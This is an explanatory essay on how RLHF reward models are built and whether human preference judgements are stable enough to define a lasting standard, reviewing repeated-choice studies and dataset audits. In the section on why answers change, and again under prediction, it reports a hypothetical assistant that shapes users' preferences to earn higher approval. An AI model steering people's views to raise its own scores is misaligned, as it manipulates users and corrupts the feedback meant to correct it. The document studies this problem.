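# Whether a stable standard of value can be learned from unstable human feedback

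## How human judgements become a reward model, and what "stable" could mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to give answers that people judge to be good. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a numerical score. Developers then adjust the AI system until its answers score highly. The method is useful where nobody can write down a rule that separates the better answer from the worse, as with tone, tact, or how much caution a medical question calls for. The resulting scoring function is a value specification, meaning that it ranks conduct as better or worse, including in cases nobody has judged.

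A reward model is trained on an approval signal, meaning any record of people judging outputs favourably or unfavourably, such as comparisons, ratings or thumbs-up clicks. A person may pick one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday, opinions shift over months, and a system that talks with people every day can change what they approve of. Whether a lasting standard of good behaviour can be learned from such a record depends on why the judgements change and on what "lasting" means.

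### One comparison, from rater to trained system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human comparisons to train systems on Atari games and simulated robot tasks. They wanted a way to teach goals that are easy to recognise but very hard to write as a formula, such as having a robot scramble an egg. Contractors watched two clips, each a second or two long, and said which was better, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same idea to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written requests. The outline of their method still holds, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he revised in September 2026, describes RLHF as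 now one stage in a longer training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A warmly says that panic is normal and suggests doing one practice run, then resting. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise a few times and stop overthinking. A labeller reads both and picks A.

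The dataset records that judgement as three pieces of text: the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to supply such judgements. To save time, they asked the contractors to rank four to nine answers at once, then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gives six pairs for four answers and thirty-six for nine. Some developers also ask how much better the preferred answer is. Most then discard that rating and train only on the choice, as Lambert notes in a lecture on preference data.

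Next the developers fit the reward model. They take a language model, remove the last layer, the one that predicts words, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. Then they adjust the whole until chosen answers tend to score above rejected ones. The rule that ties scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x, and d for the gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). Then

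P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap d. If the two answers score the same, d is 0 and the labeller is equally likely to pick either. If A scores 1.5 higher, e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, and 1 divided by 1.22 is about 0.82, so the labeller picks A about 82% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. In both systems only differences matter. Adding ten to every score would change no prediction, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers.

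For each recorded comparison, the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1.5, the penalty is 0.20 if the labeller picks A and 1.70 if the labeller picks B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the total penalty. If a hundred labellers judged this one pair and 82 picked A, the total would be lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1.5. A real dataset may hold only one judgement of a given pair, and the model then has to infer the gap from similar pairs.

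What remains is to train the AI system itself, which the field calls the policy. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. No person judges anything at this stage; Ouyang and colleagues used some 31,000 prompts without a single human label. The reward model is reliable only for text like the text it learned from, so developers subtract a penalty for straying, and the quantity they maximise is

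average score − β × (KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model)

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly training penalises that difference. One labeller's preference for a warm reply to a nervous speaker slightly raises the probability of warm replies to nervous job applicants and to patients waiting for test results, even though the labeller wasn't thinking of them.

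Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), a shortcut that trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For a policy that maximises the quantity above, an answer's score r equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore replace r with that expression in the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the result.

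### What the score leaves out

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) follows standard practice in defining the reward function r, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Its inputs don't include the date of the judgement or who made it. DPO leaves these out too, since it trains on the same three pieces of text: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues describe the data as a "static dataset" of comparisons, all drawn from one distribution of human preferences.

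The 82% above could come from 82 people who would always pick the warm answer and 18 who would always pick the blunt one, or from a hundred people who each waver and pick the warm answer about four times out of five. It could also arise if everyone preferred the blunt answer until some date and the warm one afterwards, with 82 of the hundred judgements made after the switch. The fitted gap is 1.5 in every case, so these differences are lost. A developer who kept names and dates could tell the situations apart, but the standard formula uses neither. Statisticians do have versions in which scores vary with time.

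Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the system to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and their own researchers, and that this is narrower than "human values". The labellers were not the users who had written the requests.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the habit of treating preferences as fixed to the history of reinforcement learning. The field developed partly from control engineering, where the reward for a given action in a given state is a fixed quantity, such as the energy a machine uses. RLHF kept the optimisation tools but replaced the fixed quantity with human preferences. They say practitioners assume without argument, among other things, that the reward function remains a sound target when preferences shift with time and context. They also point out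 that labelling many examples in a row can itself shift a labeller's preferences, while training treats the examples as independent.

Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that could cope with a changing reward, but they expected the change to be in their own estimate of the reward as more comparisons came in. They fitted this estimate to all the comparisons collected so far, early and late judgements together.

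The method has two fair defences. First, as Ouyang and colleagues note, developers can keep collecting comparisons on the newest policy and fit a new reward model to them. That helps, although each round yields another undated score, and somebody still has to decide whether to keep last year's comparisons. Second, the assumption does no harm for a great many comparisons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) severely criticise current practice, but they accept that people probably have steady preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one. They find the problem in judgements about harm, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice, which are also the judgements that a standard of good behaviour most needs.

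### Why the same person answers differently

Response instability occurs when the same person answers the same question differently on different occasions. How often this happens is an empirical question, which the next section covers. It appears in the data as a choice of A one day and B another, and it can have at least four different causes.

An inconsistent judgement may be a slip, caused by tiredness or a misread line, rather than a change in the labeller's preference. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for labellers sometimes picking the lower-scoring answer, but it makes this extremely rare when the gap in scores is large, and people make slips even when the choice is easy. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the modelled chance of picking the worse clip never falls below 5%. Slips of this kind are the easiest case to handle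 because they favour neither answer, so their effect averages out with more data.

A man buying paint for his hallway has never thought about shades of off-white. He picks the creamier one under the shop's lamps, but would have picked the other by the window. He hasn't misreported his preference, because he had no ranking before he chose. This is a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations are salient at the time. Ghafouri and colleagues hold that such answers carry a partial signal, because they reveal something about which considerations the person weighs. They distinguish these answers from non-attitudes, which come from people who have no opinion on the question and reply because someone asked, as when a labeller has to rate a routine greeting. They argue that if a labeller picks A in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference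 can be defensible. But the 75% could also come from the order in which the answers appeared on the screen, or from somebody with no view at all, and a model of noisy choice does not separate these cases. Collecting more data averages over the contexts that the developers happened to use, so the result still depends partly on which contexts those were.

Preference drift is a change over time in what a person or population prefers, as distinct from random variation around an unchanged preference. A beginner at cooking wants every step of a recipe explained, but a year later wants only the quantities and the oven temperature. More comparisons from the first year would only measure that year's preference more precisely. Some drift is legitimate, meaning that it ought to alter the standard, for instance because it came from reflection or new information. The nervous speaker will know more about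 both answers after the talk, but labellers usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, a limitation that *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) discusses at length. Other drift is not legitimate, as when a labeller grows bored and starts judging by length alone. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or wandering attention, which is hard to do with a record that contains only choices.

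Finally, the AI system may have caused the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so the assistant soothes her, and she ends up content but eating badly. The training objective contains an influence incentive, which means that the system can score well by changing people's preferences. Influence is not in itself a fault, since a good teacher also changes what a pupil approves of. But this case differs from ordinary drift because the system has helped produce the judgements that are supposed to correct it. Collecting more comparisons from Alice would not reveal the problem, because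 she is now content.

A single changed answer could have any of these causes, so researchers have to design the study to tell them apart. Asking again within the hour will catch slips and constructed preferences but little drift. Asking again after some months will catch all of them together. Isolating the AI system's effect also requires a comparison with similar people who did not use it.

### Three questions inside "stable"

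Calling a learned standard "stable" can mean that the estimate settles as data grow, that it predicts the same people's later judgements, or that when those people change their minds, they or anyone else should still follow it. The following sections answer these separate questions in turn.

An estimate can be statistically stable and still be useless. Suppose 82 percent of people prefer the warm answer in January and only 18 percent do in July. If we pool equal numbers of comparisons from the two months, the warm answer wins about half the time, and the fitted gap between the two answers gets closer to zero as we add comparisons. The estimate is stable, but it doesn't describe what people thought in either month.

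Prediction is a stricter test because it requires checking in July whether January's scores still fit the same people's judgements. The pooled score of zero fails this test. But a reward model can also pass it for a bad reason. If the AI system has spent the spring persuading its users of the views that earn it high scores, their July judgements will match the January model very well, and the model's accuracy will reflect the system's influence on them.

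In the first version of Alice's story, she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and some time later she asks it to order her a burger. A standard fitted to the first instruction predicts the second badly. She may have foreseen this request and wanted the assistant to refuse it. Or she may have since decided that an occasional burger does her no harm, in which case the old standard is out of date. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences should have authority in such a case. Keswani and colleagues, writing about who should receive a donor kidney, ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither. Collecting more comparisons will not settle the question, because each one adds a judgement made at a particular time without showing whether judgements from that time should have authority.

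## Experiments that ask the same people the same question again

Researchers rarely check whether a labeller would give the same answer twice. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics research, which found that 56 of more than 80,000 report how well labellers agreed with their own earlier labels. Labelling teams usually measure agreement between different people instead. This is no substitute, because two labellers can disagree with each other while each stays perfectly consistent. The more detailed evidence on how people's answers change comes from moral psychology, where researchers have given the same people the same hard choices several times over a week or two.

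### Disguising a repeated question

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked online volunteers which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. For example, Patient A might gain ten years of life from the transplant, be underweight and have an elderly relative to support, while Patient B might gain twenty years, be obese and support nobody.

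Participants who recognised a question might repeat their old answer from memory, and the experiment would then measure recall. To prevent this, the researchers hid six recurring pairs among the 60 comparisons in each session, most of which had randomly drawn features. They also varied which patient appeared on the left and shuffled the order of the features. Each recurring pair came up once a session in the first experiment and twice in the second. Two further comparisons tested attention by including a patient whose life the transplant would shorten. The results include only people who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions, which was 19 of 30 recruits in the first experiment and 52 of 82 in the second.

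Keswani and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, ran a larger version with eight features per patient. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about 45 hours apart on average. Six pairs recurred twice in every session, again with sides and features shuffled. The team designed these pairs to differ in difficulty. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were tied. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

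In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to cause one death to save five people. In one, a visitor to a chemical plant can divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one. The 288 participants rated six such acts on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated them again six to eight days later. To disguise the repetition, the researchers changed only the characters' names.

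### How often answers change, and on which questions

The kidney studies measure response stability as the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to the same pair of patients. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable on that pair, and the remaining 20% is their response instability. The measure can't fall below 50%, and it makes people look a little steadier than they are. A participant who tossed a coin at each of six presentations would score about 66% on average. Response instability also differs from the chance that two answers conflict. A person who is 86% stable has an instability of 14%, but would give different answers on roughly one pair of occasions in four.

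Boerstler and colleagues found stability of 99% or higher on the easy pairs, where almost everyone favoured the same patient, and 86–88% on the controversial pairs in the second experiment. Their abstract gives instability on controversial pairs as around 10–18%, but the averages they list for the pairs that actually divided participants range from 10% to 14%. Individual participants' stability ranged from 50% to 100%, and five of the 52 never changed an answer on any repeated pair. Keswani and colleagues report average instability of 6–20%, lowest on the two lopsided pairs.

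The dilemmas gave similar results. On average, 14% of participants crossed the midpoint of the scale within a week, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. This ranged from 8% for a surgeon who could kill one patient to supply organs for five to 20% for the poisonous gas. About half of all ratings changed, but 46% of participants never crossed the midpoint on any of the six dilemmas. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared the dilemmas with the items of two general questionnaires about morality and found all three similarly stable, which suggests that the changes are not due to sacrificial dilemmas being contrived.

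Carelessness doesn't explain much of this instability. On one of the controversial kidney pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, and the other two pairs showed the same pattern. In the second experiment, participants also saw a window asking them to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. This check would not catch a misread line, however. The amount of information doesn't explain the instability either. One easy pair differed on five features, as the controversial pairs did, and people were still 99% stable on it.

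People are more likely to change their answer when the choice is close for them. Both teams fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant, with a weight for every feature, and used it to score the two patients in each repeated pair. The smaller the gap between the scores, the less stable the answers were. Boerstler and colleagues' test is partly circular, because they fitted the weights to all of a person's answers, and a changed answer on a repeated pair would itself pull the estimated gap towards zero. Keswani and colleagues fitted the weights only to the other comparisons and still found the link.

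This is fairly good news for reward models. A Bradley-Terry scorer with fixed scores would behave in much the same way, since with a gap of 1.8 between two patients it chooses the higher-scoring one 86% of the time. People's answers could therefore be as unstable as they were on controversial pairs without anyone changing their mind. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some participants may simply be indifferent between two patients and pick either, so their answers vary even though their way of deciding stays the same. They also point out two difficulties. A learner most needs the answers to close cases, which are the least repeatable, because they carry the most information about where a person draws the line. The choice also matters to the two patients, even if the person making it is indifferent.

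There is less evidence on AI answers themselves, but it points the same way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how people want an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Ten participants came back after three days and judged the same pairs of answers with their earlier choices hidden. Verdicts of "slightly better" repeated so poorly that the researchers tested their models only on pairs judged "much better". This makes the test less noisy but also easier, since it leaves out the pairs on which people waver. The difference in repeatability also suggests that developers who discard ratings of how strong a preference is, as most do, lose a readily available clue to which choices would repeat.

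*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports steadier annotators. They compared pairs of AI answers in form, in meaning and overall, then saw some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But comparing the form of two texts is closer to describing them than to preferring one, so this steadiness may not extend to judging which answer is better.

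### Whether the person's way of deciding changes

Answers to six repeated pairs reveal little about how someone decides in general, so both kidney teams fitted a separate statistical model to the 60 choices each participant made in each session. They then checked how often a participant's models from different sessions predicted the same choice of patient.

With one type of model, Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on about 74%. This gap probably understates how much more people resemble themselves than each other, because the researchers fitted the same-person models to one session at a time and the different-person models to all of each person's sessions, and a model fitted to fewer choices is less exact. They also simulated participants who always applied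 one fixed rule, and models of these participants agreed from session to session only about 88% of the time. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions would therefore appear even if that person never wavered, because 60 choices are too few to recover a rule exactly. The remaining eight or nine points are evidence that something about real people differs between sessions.

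Keswani and colleagues call their version of this measure model stability and correct it for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two session models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by luck, model stability is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. The team found that stability falls as the time between sessions grows, with a Spearman correlation of −0.12. Their text mistakenly calls this correlation "positive", although it has a minus sign and they conclude that agreement declines. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance in such a large sample, but it is weak. Differences in elapsed time account for less than 2% of the variation in stability rank.

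People might change in different ways that the average doesn't show, so the researchers split the participants into four groups, using the median of response stability and the median of model stability.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of each session | People | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They start with a fairly simple way of deciding and rely more and more on the feature they find most important |
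| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same narrowing, from a more complex starting point |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They weigh many features in every session and change the weights little; the complexity itself may make their answers waver |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They change the weights a great deal between sessions, or answer partly at random |

The cut-offs are medians, so half of any sample would fall on the unstable side of each one, however steady its members were. The labels only show how stable these participants were relative to each other.

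The evidence for narrowing is a change in entropy, which is high when a person's model spreads its weight evenly over many features and low when one or two dominate. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with stable answers (correlations of −0.23 and −0.19) but hardly changed in the group with unstable answers and stable models.

It is harder to establish why 153 people were unstable on both measures. Keswani and colleagues report that the importance these people gave to different features shifted strongly as the sessions went on, with a correlation of 0.74. But the measure adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can only rise. It would rise even for someone whose priorities never changed but who answered partly at random, because the models fitted to their sessions would still differ. The researchers mention random answering as a possible explanation, and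 this group did decide faster than the people with unstable answers and stable models.

### What instability does to prediction

An AI system that learns from such people has to predict answers they haven't given yet. Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model with a neural network on 80% of each participant's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

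They also trained a single model, a version of the small language model GPT-2, on half of everybody's answers pooled together. With this model, the difference between the same two groups was only 0.05, but pooling had not made the unsteady people easier to predict. The pooled model made more errors than the individual models for every group, and it did slightly worse on the steadiest people than on the two middle groups, probably because a model of the whole population fits nobody's personal rule well. Ordinary reward models also pool their labellers' answers, so a small gap in accuracy between steady and unsteady labellers may only mean that the model predicts neither group especially well.

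If people's answers vary only at random, a model trained on them should predict later answers equally badly no matter how much time has passed. Its errors should grow as the training data age if preferences are changing. The researchers tested this by training a model on one session and using it to predict answers in the sessions that followed. For the least stable group, the error rose significantly over time when the model was trained on the first, third or fourth session, and the rise was just short of significant when it was trained on the second.

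The rise is small, however. In the appendix regressions, the error for the least stable group increases by a little under one percentage point each time the number of questions since the first session doubles. The slopes for the other groups are mixed, and a few are slightly negative. Over about a week, some participants' instability harmed prediction far more than the age of the data did.

The repeated pairs could help separate the two effects. Each pair appeared twice within a session as well as across sessions, and someone who gives a different answer within twenty minutes has probably not changed their moral views. The main measure of response stability combines both kinds of repetition, but Keswani and colleagues have released their data, so others can analyze them separately.

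### Fatigue or a matured view

A participant might weigh life expectancy, dependents, waiting time and drinking habits in her first session, but by the fourth give the kidney to whoever would gain the most years, almost regardless of the other factors. She may be tired and taking a shortcut, in which case a system should learn from the early sessions, when she was still considering all the factors. Or she may have learned what she really cares about from more than an hour of hard choices, in which case the later sessions are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues discuss both explanations for the narrowing they observed and conclude that a record of choices can't show which is right, since the same sequence of choices fits both.

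The two groups with complex models pose a similar problem. Their views may not have formed yet, in which case researchers should keep asking and use the later answers. Or participants may think they should reconsider a decision about a kidney each time, in which case the researchers suggest using participants' present answers and showing them where they have contradicted themselves.

The narrowing carried over from one session to the next. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were roughly two days apart, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off in between, and the carryover is evidence against it as the explanation. But the narrowing would also carry over if participants had found a quick way through the paid survey and kept using it.

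Participants' accounts of their own choices slightly favour the shortcut explanation. Those who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched the fitted models worst in the groups with stable answers, because people rated more features as important than their choices reflected. If their views had matured into a simple rule, they might have been expected to state it. But the difference was only just significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared rankings or written descriptions instead.

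To test more directly whether people change their moral judgements for reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third sitting after another week. They argued that a change made for a reason should usually last. But participants who had crossed the midpoint between the first and second sittings had about five times the odds of crossing it between the second and third as those who hadn't. This suggests that many of the changes weren't made for reasons, but because the comparison is with people who hadn't crossed the midpoint earlier, it doesn't show what share of the changes lasted.

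They also expected reflective people to revise their judgements more often, but questionnaires on open-minded thinking and enjoyment of mental effort, and a test of careful reasoning, barely predicted who did. Finally, they asked participants whether they had changed their mind on any dilemma after thinking about it or talking it over. About 16% said they had, and these people accounted for only about 19% of the reversals between sittings. That figure would miss reasons that people failed to notice or report. Even so, all three tests, though imperfect, indicate that most week-to-week reversals on these dilemmas were probably not considered changes of view.

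People who label data for hours may change their answers because they have learned something. One practitioner interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* said that a labeller's understanding of what is being measured changes as the work goes on. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studies how labellers' competence develops by having the same people label the same texts before and after a longer labelling job. If labellers do improve, then low agreement with their earlier answers is partly a sign of progress, and a developer who dropped everyone with a poor repeat score would lose some of the people who had learned most.

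Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people to explain their choices. That would help, but explanations can also be wrong. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, some participants said they had changed their mind even though they had given the same ratings throughout.

### How far a week of hypothetical choices reaches

The participants in these studies were lay people with nothing at stake, and their choices didn't affect who received a kidney. Doctors might answer more consistently, or might change their answers for different reasons. This limitation matters more for transplant policy than for reward models, whose labellers are often paid contractors making quick judgements about situations that aren't their own. The median answer in the second experiment by Boerstler and colleagues took six seconds, not much longer than the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors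 spent on a pair of clips.

Dropout is a harder problem. Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. Only 404 of those gave valid answers in three or more sessions, and 132 completed all five. People who return four times are probably more conscientious than people who leave after the first session. If conscientious people also change their answers less often, the true rate of instability is higher than 6–20%. Dropout most weakens the evidence on change over time, because the test that starts from the fourth session uses only the few people who came back for a fifth.

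The studies are also too short to show whether a labeller who gives the same answer all week will still hold that view a year later. Participants who finished all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, and the kidney and dilemma studies with more sittings or longer gaps ended after about two weeks. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods and leave testing this to future research. Their figures can't be projected forward with any confidence, because the weak decline in agreement might continue for months or level off once people had got used to the task.

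## What audits of existing preference datasets find

Preference datasets seldom repeat questions on purpose, as the kidney and dilemma experiments did, so an auditor has to look for accidental repeats or for two items so alike that a consistent person should score them alike. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two public datasets. Their abstract reports that inconsistency is systematic and leans in one direction. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters, it reports, changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100. The inconsistency is real, but the paper's own appendices support smaller figures.

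### Near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

The first dataset, PRISM, contains scores from 1 to 100 that people gave to language models' replies in conversations. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They kept pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the differences within a person.

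| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's own rate | Mean gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% | 23.7 |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% | 16.3 |

The PRISM row seems to mix two different counts of similar pairs. A robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same 0.9 cut-off but finds 43,933 similar pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. The row's median of 56.4% fits that larger pool, while its 19.9% fits the smaller one.

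Neither count is limited to identical replies, because the researchers measured similarity between prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same reply. Someone who gets a good answer and a poor answer to the same question should score them differently. Differences between replies may also explain why the rate in the larger pool stays between 54% and 55% as the similarity cut-off rises from 0.6 to an exact match. If people were reacting to small differences in the prompts, their scores should have become more consistent as the prompts became more similar.

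In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. In four of the seven pairs, the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful. In one of these pairs, for example, one prompt asks how a school records its pupils' grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps. By the appendix's definitions, people rated the prompt judged more harmful over 15 points higher in 106 cases, as the researchers expected. (The main text defines this category differently, but its definition doesn't fit the reported averages.) Those 106 sensible judgements make up 44% of the 240 "inconsistencies".

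A stricter count leaves 78 observations, or 11.6%. In 47 of them, the two scores differed by more than 30 points although the researchers considered the prompts equivalent. In the other 31, the person rated the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. These requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording affected the group as a whole, not just a few careless people. Only 5% of people scored two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart.

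The researchers acknowledge that a single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and that judgement is open to dispute. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each starting prompt, running from benign to plainly harmful, and kept at most two. Two very similar prompts may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded prompts, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave answers at least 15 points apart on equivalent wordings.

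### Four kinds of answer

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types, two of which come from older research on surveys and decisions.

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to Converse's 1964 study of public opinion. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their later answers to the same questions, which suggested that many had no settled opinion. Later researchers proposed that such people answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that the spread of answers changes greatly when a survey offers "I don't know". Preference datasets rarely offer an equivalent. *The Past, Present and Better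 Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, found that comparison tasks mostly give raters no way to reject both answers.

The idea that people construct their preferences owes much to Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people have no complete ranking of their options to consult. One sign is that people may choose A over B and yet rate B higher. Another is that they choose differently when the same odds are described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality". The gap between choices and ratings complicates the audit, since PRISM and PluriHarms record ratings while most reward models learn from comparisons. A reply whose score falls from 87 to 54 when it is rated again may still be preferred to the same alternative both times.

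| Type | Example from PRISM | Test | Proposed treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Ask again later | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
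| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Vary the order of presentation; look for scores that make no sense | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing with a political claim about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | Check for stability over time and across wordings, a fit with related views, and a match with behaviour | Train on it, and represent differences between people | 1 |

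The researchers interpret the last example as a real but unsettled view because the scores are moderate and people care about the topic.

In all 44 cases, raters had answered differently when asked again, so the researchers couldn't use that inconsistency to sort the cases into types. Instead, they read the content and judged, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. The paper treats this pattern as evidence that the four types capture something real, but it follows largely from the criteria the researchers used. Some raters may also have had reasons for changing their scores. PRISM raters score replies in the course of whole conversations, and one person who gave 90 and then 59 to a reply that steered away from a discussion of slavery may have tired of being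 deflected.

The 57% figure for non-attitudes is a share of the large self-contradictions, not of all ratings, because the researchers didn't examine cases where people scored the same reply consistently. The sample also gives little support to the paper's claim that these failures are common in the value judgements that matter most for alignment. Only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden content, while 26 were pleasantries or factual questions. We can't tell which kind of content has the higher rate without knowing how many value-laden replies people scored twice.

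None of these tests would catch a rater who consistently interprets the question in an unintended way. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both may repeat their scores perfectly while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups for this problem.

### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others

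Studies in which people relabel the same material show that how often they agree with their earlier labels depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert annotated the grammar of formulaic medieval Latin documents and met the same phrases again weeks or months later, with no record of the earlier decisions. The expert chose the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and the same governing word every time. The paper calls these figures an upper bound because recurring phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

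*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story, then repeat the task months later. The expert chose much the same boundaries both times, but the labels were less repeatable. The labels followed much the same sequence but started one step apart, so counting mismatches would make a fairly consistent interpretation look inconsistent.

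Choices between AI answers appear to be even less repeatable than the Latin grammar. The ten returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better", although a difference that large could easily arise by chance in so few comparisons. They could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 32% may have been ties rather than reversals.

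Agreement between different people often falls in a similar range. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among people choosing between two AI answers, above the 60–75% it gives for comparison. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found about 70% agreement between annotators and domain experts. The remaining 20 or 30% may come from people wavering rather than from differences in values. If two people have exactly the same leanings, but each wavers enough to repeat a choice only 68% of the time, they will also agree with each other only 68% of the time. Without repeating questions, a developer can't tell such a pair from two people who never waver but want different things on about a third of the items.

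Annotators can also disagree with each other even when each is consistent. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether posts stigmatised mental illness fell from 0.62 to 0.39 when a new annotator joined. The newcomer saw stigma in 67% of items, while the two returning annotators saw it in 30% and 25%. The newcomer seems to have had a lower threshold for what counts as stigma, and may have applied it with complete consistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators barely changed their own ratings on repeated pairs, but their judgments of similarity of meaning correlated with each other at only 0.45.

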